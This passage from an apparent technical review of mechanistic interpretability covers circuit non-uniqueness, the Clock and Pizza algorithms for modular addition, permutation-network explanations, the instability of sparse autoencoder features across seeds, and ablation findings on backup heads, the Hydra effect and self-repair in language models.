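If the experimenter sets $h_1$ to its average of 0.5 instead of 0, the output at $x = 0$ becomes 0.5, and $\{h_2\}$ is no longer a perfect circuit. A neuron's activation may also never be zero in practice. In one experiment from *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, but replacing their activations with values from other questions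 had almost no effect. The activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12, so they could have carried little information about a particular city.

Hadad and colleagues measured how much the replacement value matters in four small vision models. They searched for circuits by replacing the removed parts with zeros or averages, then used formal verification to check whether each circuit stayed accurate for every value those parts could take within a range of inputs. Depending on the model, between 38% and 58% of the circuits found with zeros passed, and between 33% and 63% of those found with averages. When they built this check into the search, all the circuits passed and were about the same size as before, but the search took between 3 and 90 minutes instead of less than a second.

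A stricter test can also change which answer is correct. In the earlier network $y = \min(1, h_1 + h_2)$, either copying neuron alone is a perfect circuit if the other is set to zero. But neither passes alone if the excluded neuron can take any value it normally has, because at $x = 0$, setting that neuron to 1 makes the output 1 instead of 0. The only circuit that passes contains both neurons. Hadad and colleagues prove that a sufficiently broad test of this kind also fixes the problem with greedy search, because adding parts can then never break a faithful circuit.

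XOR has only four possible inputs, and two circuits that agree on all of them may disagree elsewhere. At $(0.5, 0.5)$, the ReLU network above outputs 1, while the other ReLU version, $\max(0, x_1-x_2) + \max(0, x_2-x_1)$, outputs 0. Testing in-between inputs would distinguish the two networks, but this is only useful if the researcher wants to explain what the network does there, since the task doesn't define a correct answer for those inputs.

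### From toy networks to language models

There are reasons to expect both less and more ambiguity in a language model than in an XOR network. Two binary inputs allow only 16 possible logic functions, so a circuit could easily compute the right one by accident, but 10 binary inputs allow $2^{1024}$, a number with more than 300 digits, which makes accidental agreement much less likely. However, a larger network has many more candidate circuits. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which give about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets of heads. That is too many to check, and even if only a tiny fraction were faithful, there could still be a huge number of faithful circuits.

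Méloux and colleagues also studied a more realistic task, using a network that classifies handwritten digits. They searched only part of the network and found 3,209 valid circuits. The ambiguity therefore isn't limited to logic functions, though the part they searched was still small enough to enumerate.

Another way to keep the count manageable is to test every subset of a few neurons in a large model. Yavuz did this with questions that require two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba, its main character, and then to Scar, the villain. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asks only for the intermediate answer, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This usually changed the model's preferred answer from the final one (Scar) to the intermediate one (Simba), while replacing 12 random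 neurons never did. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

On the *Lion King* question, as few as 4 neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. Across the three models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing the results for one of the models, so the link between confidence and having two such subsets needs a fresh test.

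These results are the closest counterpart in a pretrained language model to the XOR counts, but Yavuz looked for neurons that could change the right answer, whereas Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits that could produce it on their own. Many different disturbances might push an uncertain model towards another answer. Copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the model's preference for the correct answer, so part of the effect was general disruption. The experiment could also miss alternatives outside the 12 chosen neurons, so the 11 cases without separate subsets don't establish a unique mechanism.

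*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports whole circuits in language models that differ in structure but are interchangeable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that faithful circuits for the same task can have little overlap.

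## Training again from a new random seed

Researchers can't count every explanation of a large network, but they can retrain it and see which findings recur. They keep the data and architecture fixed and change the random seed, which sets the starting weights and often the order of the training data. A finding that appears in every run probably reflects the task, the architecture or the training method rather than a particular seed.

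More training runs give a rare mechanism more chances to appear. If a mechanism arises in one run out of ten, the chance that it never appears is 66% with four runs and 12% with 20.

Even if every run produces the same network, that network may have more than one explanation. In the earlier network $y = \min(1, h_1 + h_2)$, for example, either copying neuron would still be a sufficient circuit. Conversely, ten runs could produce ten different networks, each with only one explanation.

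Another version of the experiment keeps the network fixed and retrains only the tool used to interpret it, such as a sparse autoencoder. If the results differ between runs, the tool has produced several descriptions of the same activations.

### Adding on a circle

Small networks can learn to add numbers modulo $p$, which means keeping only the remainder after division by $p$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, $10 + 3 = 1$. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small transformers did this by turning addition into rotation. (Grokking is a network's late improvement on examples it hasn't seen, long after it has memorised its training data.)

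The method is now known as the Clock algorithm. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and the frequency $k$ is a whole number. The network stores the coordinates $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ and combines those of $a$ and $b$ by multiplication:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

These are the coordinates of the sum. If $a+b$ exceeds $p$, the extra $p$ only adds $k$ full turns. The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by

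$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos wc + \sin(w(a+b))\sin wc = \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

For a prime $p$, this score equals 1 for the right answer and is lower for all others, but the margin can be tiny. With $p = 59$ and $k = 1$, an answer off by 1 scores 0.994. With $k = 17$, that answer scores −0.24, but one off by 7 scores 0.994. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the margin between the right answer and all the others.

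The frequencies a network uses vary from run to run. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) lists them for four networks trained on addition modulo 113: 16, 30 and 56 in the first, 43, 49, 52 and 53 in the second, 19, 25, 33 and 56 in the third, and 11, 12 and 18 in the fourth. Only 56 appears in more than one network. In each network, a formula based on its own frequencies explained 95% to 98% of the variation in the logits.

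The task has no preferred frequency. Doubling every number preserves addition, since $2a + 2b = 2(a+b)$, but it turns frequency $k$ into $2k$. The starting weights and the choice of training examples must therefore determine which frequencies a network uses. The use of frequency 16 is a finding about one run, whereas all four networks combine a few frequencies.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks place numbers on circles but don't use the Clock. Their alternative, the Pizza algorithm, averages the two points instead of multiplying coordinates. The average is

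$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The first factor can be negative, so a pair may fall on either side of the centre, and the network has to treat both sides alike. Absolute values make this possible, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$. They are also easy for a ReLU network to compute, since $|z| = \max(0,z) + \max(0,-z)$. The score for $c$ becomes approximately

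$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

This score is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the inputs. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is at the centre. The average of 2 and 8 is also at the centre, so the average on one circle doesn't distinguish the two pairs, even though their sums are 8 and 10.

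The extra factor lets researchers test which algorithm a network uses. Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer with constant attention weights, which prevent attention from multiplying the inputs, to do addition modulo 59. When they isolated one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula explained 75%. The network's accuracy rose from 33% with one circle to 91% with three, because each circle fails on different input pairs. A standard transformer, which behaved like a Clock, reached 100% with its first three circles.

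They then trained networks with attention between these two extremes. Weak attention led to the Pizza and strong attention to the Clock. The boundary was fairly sharp and moved towards stronger attention as the networks got wider. Networks near it may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. In these experiments, the architecture strongly influenced which algorithm a network learned, while changing the seed within a single architecture changed the frequencies.

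Many networks fitted neither description. Among the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% had circular embeddings by the researchers' strict standard. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nonetheless calls the circle a robust regularity and cites seven earlier studies. The regularity may partly reflect the architectures used in those studies.

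### One account of the Clock and the Pizza

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later proposed an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem as a description that covers both algorithms. The exact theorem implies that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine any number from 0 to 14. For example, if the remainders are 2 and 3, the number is 8.

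A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a network can use a circle in a similar way. At frequency 15, one full turn takes $59/15 \approx 3.9$ steps. In one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks, if a neuron tuned to that frequency responded strongly to $a$, it also responded strongly to $a+4$ and $a-4$. This circle therefore narrows the sum to about every fourth number, and circles with other spacings narrow it further. The same pattern appeared in a Clock network.

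*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compared the activations of groups of neurons, again using Zhong and colleagues' trained networks. In both the Clock and the Pizza, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the activations formed the same kind of disc. In a network that received the two numbers side by side instead of adding their embeddings, the activations formed a doughnut shape.

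These results are compatible with the earlier distinction. Zhong and colleagues measured how the logits and gradients depend on the inputs, and the two types of network differ in both. The Clock and the Pizza are different mechanisms if an explanation must predict that dependence, but they can count as one if it only has to state how partial information about the sum combines into an answer.

### Two explanations of permutation networks

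Another dispute concerned explanations of the same kind of network trained on a different task. A permutation rearranges a list, and the product of two permutations is the result of applying one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, which form the group $S_5$. The network receives two of these permutations and must output their product. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), for example, trains the network on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and tests it on the remaining 8,640, which are new combinations of permutations it saw in training.

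Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *Neural Networks Learn Representation Theory*, proposed an algorithm that generalises the Clock. It assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each permutation $a$, so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation. The network is supposed to multiply the matrices and score each answer $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

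where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c = ab$, because the three matrices then multiply to the identity. For modular addition, $\rho(a)$ rotates the plane by the angle $wa$, and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, or twice the Clock's score.

The fit was less complete for permutations than for addition. In one $S_5$ network, two representations explained 99.9% of the variation in the embeddings, but the formula explained only 59% of the variation in the logits.

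Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but reached a different conclusion. Their explanation relies on cosets, which are blocks of related permutations, such as the 24 that send object 1 to place 3.

A neuron can test whether the product sends 1 to 5. The permutation applied first sends 1 to some place $m$ and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron for $m = 1, 2, 3, 4$ or $5$. The permutation applied second sends some place $n$ to 5 and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for $n = 1, 2, 3, 4$ or $5$. The contributions sum to zero only if $m = n$, which is exactly when the product sends 1 to 5. ReLU also outputs zero for negative sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, and together they identify the product.

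Stander and colleagues found neurons that were nearly constant on cosets across 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on the permutations of six objects. If the networks rely on these neurons, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should lower the loss, because a single neuron could then detect both positive and negative sums. In the $S_5$ networks, this change reduced the average loss from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. The researchers found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from a one-dimensional representation that marks permutations as odd or even.

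### Why both explanations were partly right

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed how both patterns could appear in the same neurons. One representation of $S_5$ acts on a four-dimensional space that contains five evenly spaced vectors. Each matrix $\rho(x)$ rearranges these vectors just as $x$ rearranges five objects. In the networks, a neuron's response to one input has the form

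$$b^\top \rho(x)\, a,$$

where $b$ is one of the five vectors and $a$ is fixed. This is a weighted sum of the entries of $\rho(x)$, which explains why Chughtai and colleagues found representations. But $b^\top\rho(x)$ is always another of the five vectors, so the response takes at most five values and is constant on each coset.

Neither earlier account fully explained how the neurons combine. Wu and colleagues proposed circuits whose neurons share the same $a$ and cover all 25 ordered pairs of the vectors. To test this, they built an idealised network that follows their explanation exactly and calculated the margin by which its logit for the right answer exceeds the others. They then calculated an upper limit on how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised network's. If the margin is larger than that limit, the real network must also give the right answer.

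The test covered 100 networks trained on $S_5$ from different starting weights. Proofs based on the new explanation guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half of them and nothing for the others. Inspection showed that 45 networks departed from the proposed circuit because $a$ varied or some pairs were missing. Proofs based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. That failure is weaker evidence against the explanation, since a correct explanation can still lead to a bound too loose to be useful.

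Training with more seeds could not have settled the original dispute, because all 100 networks fitted both earlier descriptions. Interventions didn't settle it either. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation couldn't describe, the results still supported that explanation.

Repeated training did help explain why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional representations of $S_5$ much more often than the other. Wu and colleagues point out that a complete circuit for the more common one needs at least 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 100.

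### Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations

Researchers can retrain a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features without changing the language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features, and the two saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

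Paulo and Belrose paired the autoencoders' features one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the directions that detect features and the directions that write them. A pair counted as shared if both gave the same pairing, each with a similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most 46 degrees). By this standard, the autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30%. In a comparison of nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

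Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its similarity to its assigned partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A clear interpretation is therefore not evidence that another run would find the feature.

Overlap between seeds also depends on the training method. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in autoencoders that use ReLU and an L1 penalty, as that paper did, than in TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ largest activations on each input. Overlap also fell with larger dictionaries and more active features, and rose with longer training.

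### Larger dictionaries contain different features

Agreement between seeds doesn't show that a dictionary contains the model's basic units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that 94% of features had a close match between autoencoders of the same size trained on GPT-2 small. But 657 of the 1,536 features in a larger dictionary (43%) had no close match in one with 768 features.

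Many of these features carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. One responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all of them to the smaller dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%.

Others can be combinations of simpler features, because sparsity can favour merging them, as in the earlier example of Paris and cities. A large enough dictionary can merge even independent features, such as colours and shapes, by including a separate feature for each combination, such as "blue square".

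Leask and colleagues looked for combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large first one. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. The parts were often interpretable, but overall they explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions, and the researchers don't claim that these parts are the basic units either.

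### Subspaces that recur when features don't

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For every feature in one run, they measured how often a similar feature appeared in the other 95 runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of those runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

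On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and the matching rule is looser. That rule compares only the writing directions and lets several features match the same one.

Unstable features were individually less important than stable ones. Removing four times as many of them, to allow for their lower activity, still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Their explanations were more often about spelling or punctuation and less often about phrases or broader meanings.

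The unstable features nevertheless occupied a similar region of activation space in every run. The main directions of the unstable features in one dictionary also summarised those in other dictionaries well. To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared in only about 25% of runs, because different sets of directions can describe the same plane.

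This shows that overlapping directions are enough to make features unstable, but not that they explain every unstable feature in GPT-2. The shared region is also large, so identifying it gives much less information than identifying a feature. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features spread over more than 450 dimensions, about 60% as many as the whole space's 768.

### Making the features more consistent

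More training makes features more stable, but only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Changing the type of autoencoder affected stability more. The types they compared on the same layer include JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each feature, and hierarchical TopK, which trains one dictionary for several levels of sparsity at once.

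| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

In this comparison, the more stable types reconstruct the activations less accurately. Other proposals tie features to prototypes derived from the data, put them in a fixed order of importance, or train on text that the language model itself generated. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and used those that recurred most often to start a new dictionary. After brief training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK dictionary and was more stable.

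A method can also be consistent for the wrong reason, as the earlier circuit search was with its fixed tie-breaking rule. Runs that share a seed and data will always find the same features. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind initialised all the autoencoders in its public Gemma Scope collection from one seed. They warn that this probably helped another group match features between layers. A preference for ordered features or data-based prototypes is more informative than a shared seed, but applying it still means choosing among dictionaries that may fit equally well, and that choice needs a justification beyond the agreement it produces.

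### Choosing a level that recurs

In both the addition networks and the autoencoders, the unit that researchers first reported was often too specific to recur across seeds. Retrained addition networks used different frequencies but still used several circles, and retrained autoencoders learned different individual features that occupied the same region. Hu and colleagues recommend using such results to revise the level of an explanation, since a mechanism may be stable at a higher level than the component researchers first noticed.

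The permutation networks complicate this advice, because the findings that recurred across them were about single neurons. Neurons in all 100 networks fitted the representation and coset descriptions, but the stronger claim, about how neurons combine across a larger part of the network, held for only about half of the networks.

Any claim about a trained network will hold across seeds if it is weakened enough. "The network adds correctly" is true of every successful run but doesn't explain how the network adds. "The network combines several circles" is more useful because it could be false. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, about two-thirds of the successful one-layer networks did not have the circular embeddings that this claim requires.

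## Ablation experiments on language models: backup heads and self-repair

Retraining shows which mechanisms recur across networks, but most claims about a component concern a single trained network. Researchers usually test these claims by ablation. If removing a component damages a behaviour, they conclude that the component matters. It is riskier to conclude from a lack of damage that the component doesn't matter, because another component may be able to perform the same function.

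### Removing a part and restoring it

The earlier network $y = \min(1, h_1 + h_2)$ is an OR gate. Either copying neuron is enough to make the output 1, so ablating them one at a time makes both look unimportant. If we change the output to $y = \max(0, h_1 + h_2 - 1)$, the network becomes an AND gate and needs both neurons. Setting either neuron to 0 now reduces the output to 0, so each looks essential.

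The experiment also works in reverse. When the input is 0, both neurons are 0, and a researcher can set one to 1 and see whether the output also becomes 1.

| Gate | Remove one neuron (input 1) | Restore one neuron (input 0) |
|---|---|---|
| OR | Output stays at 1, so neither looks important | Output rises to 1, so each looks sufficient |
| AND | Output falls to 0, so each looks essential | Output stays at 0, so neither looks important |

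*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how to run both tests on a language model. Suppose the prompts are "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Copying an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run, called noising, tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer "Rome". Copying in the other direction, called denoising, tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore "Rome".

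A component can pass the denoising test without being the whole mechanism, because its activation already contains the results of earlier components. In a made-up example from the same guide, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's activation brings back the prediction "Prize", even though the neuron normally depends on the head.

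Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, in which each part contributes a share of the result, as in $y = (h_1 + h_2)/2$. They prove that noising finds every part of AND and ADDER gates but can miss parts of OR gates, while denoising finds every part of OR and ADDER gates but can miss parts of AND gates. Researchers can therefore sort connections by type by running both tests. A connection that only noising detects belongs to an AND gate, and one that only denoising detects belongs to an OR gate.

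The sorting works only if the two tests are equally strict. In the ADDER example, each neuron changes the output by 0.5 under either test. If the threshold were 0.4 for noising and 0.6 for denoising, only noising would detect the neurons, and the researcher would mistake the ADDER for an AND gate. When Chen and colleagues applied the method to language models, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function.

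### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation illustrate overdetermination with a standard example that works like an OR gate. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it. According to a simple counterfactual theory, a throw caused the break only if the bottle would have survived without that throw. Neither throw passes this test, so under the theory neither one caused the break.

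In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) applies this problem to ablation and distinguishes it from preemption. In preemption, Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, and Billy's would have broken it only if hers hadn't. The earlier network with $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = \max(0, x - h_1)$ and $y = h_1 + h_2$ has this structure, because $h_2$ becomes active only if we ablate $h_1$. We can therefore tell from the intact network which neuron produces the output. In the OR gate, by contrast, both copying neurons are active, so we can't single out either one from the intact network.

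Preemption is also easier to find than simultaneous overdetermination. A researcher who knows one component can remove it and check which others start to affect the output. Simultaneous overdetermination offers no obvious starting point, so the researcher may have to test sets of components. Mueller classifies the best-known cases in language models as preemption, and noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components that promote the same output usually have additive effects, so ablating any one of them measurably changes the output.

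### The IOI circuit

One of those cases comes from the IOI task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes the earlier sentence about Mary and John, and others like it. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of their sentences, and the average difference was 3.56. They proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads that works in three main steps:

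1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output, starting with heads that affect the logits without going through other heads. Three heads strongly favoured the correct name: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the numbers give the layer and the head, both counted from zero. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers simulated each head attending fully to a name. The name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which the researchers called negative name movers, lowered the logit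 of the name they attended to.

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They searched the ablated model again and found other heads that now wrote the correct name to the output, and they called the strongest eight backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mainly copied "John".

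Faithfulness alone does not justify including the backup heads in the circuit. The full circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's, while a simpler circuit without backup heads or negative name movers came within 0.1. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to respond similarly when both lose the same heads. A circuit without backup heads fails this test because it stops working when it loses its name movers, while the full model keeps working. The published circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole class. But a targeted search found sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

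### Measuring the backup heads' contribution

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backup heads compensate. On their IOI prompts, ablating the three name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the eight backup heads' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their normal outputs during the same ablation reduced the logit difference by a further 0.57, for a total loss of 0.85 instead of 0.28.

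They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model. To see why, add a third neuron to the preemption example:

$$h_1 = x, \quad h_2 = \max(0, x - h_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, -x), \quad y = h_1 + h_2 + h_3.$$

On inputs of 0 and 1, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are both 0. Deleting either has no effect, and a small increase in either would raise the output by the same amount. But if we delete $h_1$, then $h_2$ carries the input to the output and $h_3$ still does nothing.

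Their method for finding backups therefore measures each head's ablation effect twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. The ranking separated the eight documented backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers.

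This success is partly a result of selection, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their influence after the name movers were removed. Gong and colleagues ran a more independent test, in which they held heads at their normal outputs. Holding the top eight heads in the new ranking reduced the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented eight. The published list is therefore not the only reasonable list of backup heads.

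### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds directly to the logit of the model's top-ranked next token. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and rerun the later layers.

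In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may disrupt later layers too. For example, when the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the preferred token, while other later attention layers hardly changed. They called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

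Some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the preferred token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After an ablation, these layers lowered it less, which accounted for part of the compensation. For example, if an attention layer adds 10 to a logit and a later layer responds by subtracting 7, the net contribution is 3. Ablating the attention layer also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 3. An observer who expected it to fall by 10 might think that another layer had taken over the ablated layer's function, when the later layer had only stopped subtracting.

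Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the layer's direct effect to the compensation for its loss explained 92% of the variation, the best fit of any layer. Almost all of the response at that layer came from reduced erasure.

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 learned to compensate for ablated components because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favor networks that keep working when a component fails.

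### Self-repair on ordinary text

The Mary-and-John sentences and factual prompts cover only a small part of what language models do. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual attention heads on a million tokens of general text in Pythia-1B, and ran similar tests on several other models. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

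where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect on it. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit and an ablation removes all of this, so $\Delta\text{DE} = -0.5$. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The rest of the model has made up for 0.3 of the lost 0.5. If the logit instead falls by 0.6, the result is −0.1, which means that the ablation also made later components less helpful.

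Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Compensation for removing the same head could be negligible on one token and exceed the original loss on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. Some heads had large direct effects with no clear relationship to what happened after their removal. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all these results.

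They did find two mechanisms that contribute. One is normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so dividing by its size magnifies everything that remains. If $S$ is the size before the ablation and $S'$ the size after it, and no later component changes its output, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

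For example, if the logit is 15, the same head has $\Delta\text{DE} = -0.5$, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. Self-repair is 0.29, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the lost direct effect.

In the other mechanism, individual neurons that normally erase part of a head's output erase less when the head is removed. When one head in Llama-7B was removed, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons involved varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron ranked among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

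Attention heads can do something similar. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit depend on input from the name movers. The negative heads normally attend more to "Mary" than to "John" and lower the logit of "Mary". When the researchers replaced the name movers' input to these heads with activations from a sentence about unrelated names, the heads attended almost equally to both names. Ablating the name movers therefore removes both their support for "Mary" and some of the negative heads' suppression of it.

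Rushing and Nanda also question whether the backup heads serve only as replacements. On more general text, these heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also start copying names on the IOI task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it may leave a signal that the job is done. But this can't be true of every head, because some, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have replacements.

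### Compensation as a standing response

All of these studies compared an intact model with one that had lost a component. Two measurements can't distinguish a backup that switches on after the loss from a component that always responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer.

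The researchers changed the core neurons' activations by different amounts, which they call doses. If a core neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, then at dose $\lambda$ they set it to

$$\frac{a+a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. With $a = 5$ and $a' = 1$, the activation at dose $\lambda$ is $3 + 2\lambda$, which reaches zero at a dose of −1.5. With $a = 5$ and $a' = 4$, it is $4.5 + 0.5\lambda$, which reaches zero at a dose of −9. Zero ablation can therefore be a mild intervention on one pair of statements and an extreme one on another.

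At each dose, the researchers measured how much later neurons and other directions in the model contributed to the right answer. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution roughly followed

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here "own" is a direction's contribution when the core gives no signal about whether the statement is true, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the contribution depends on that signal. A direction is a counterweight if $\gamma$ is negative, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if $\gamma$ is positive, because it passes the signal on.

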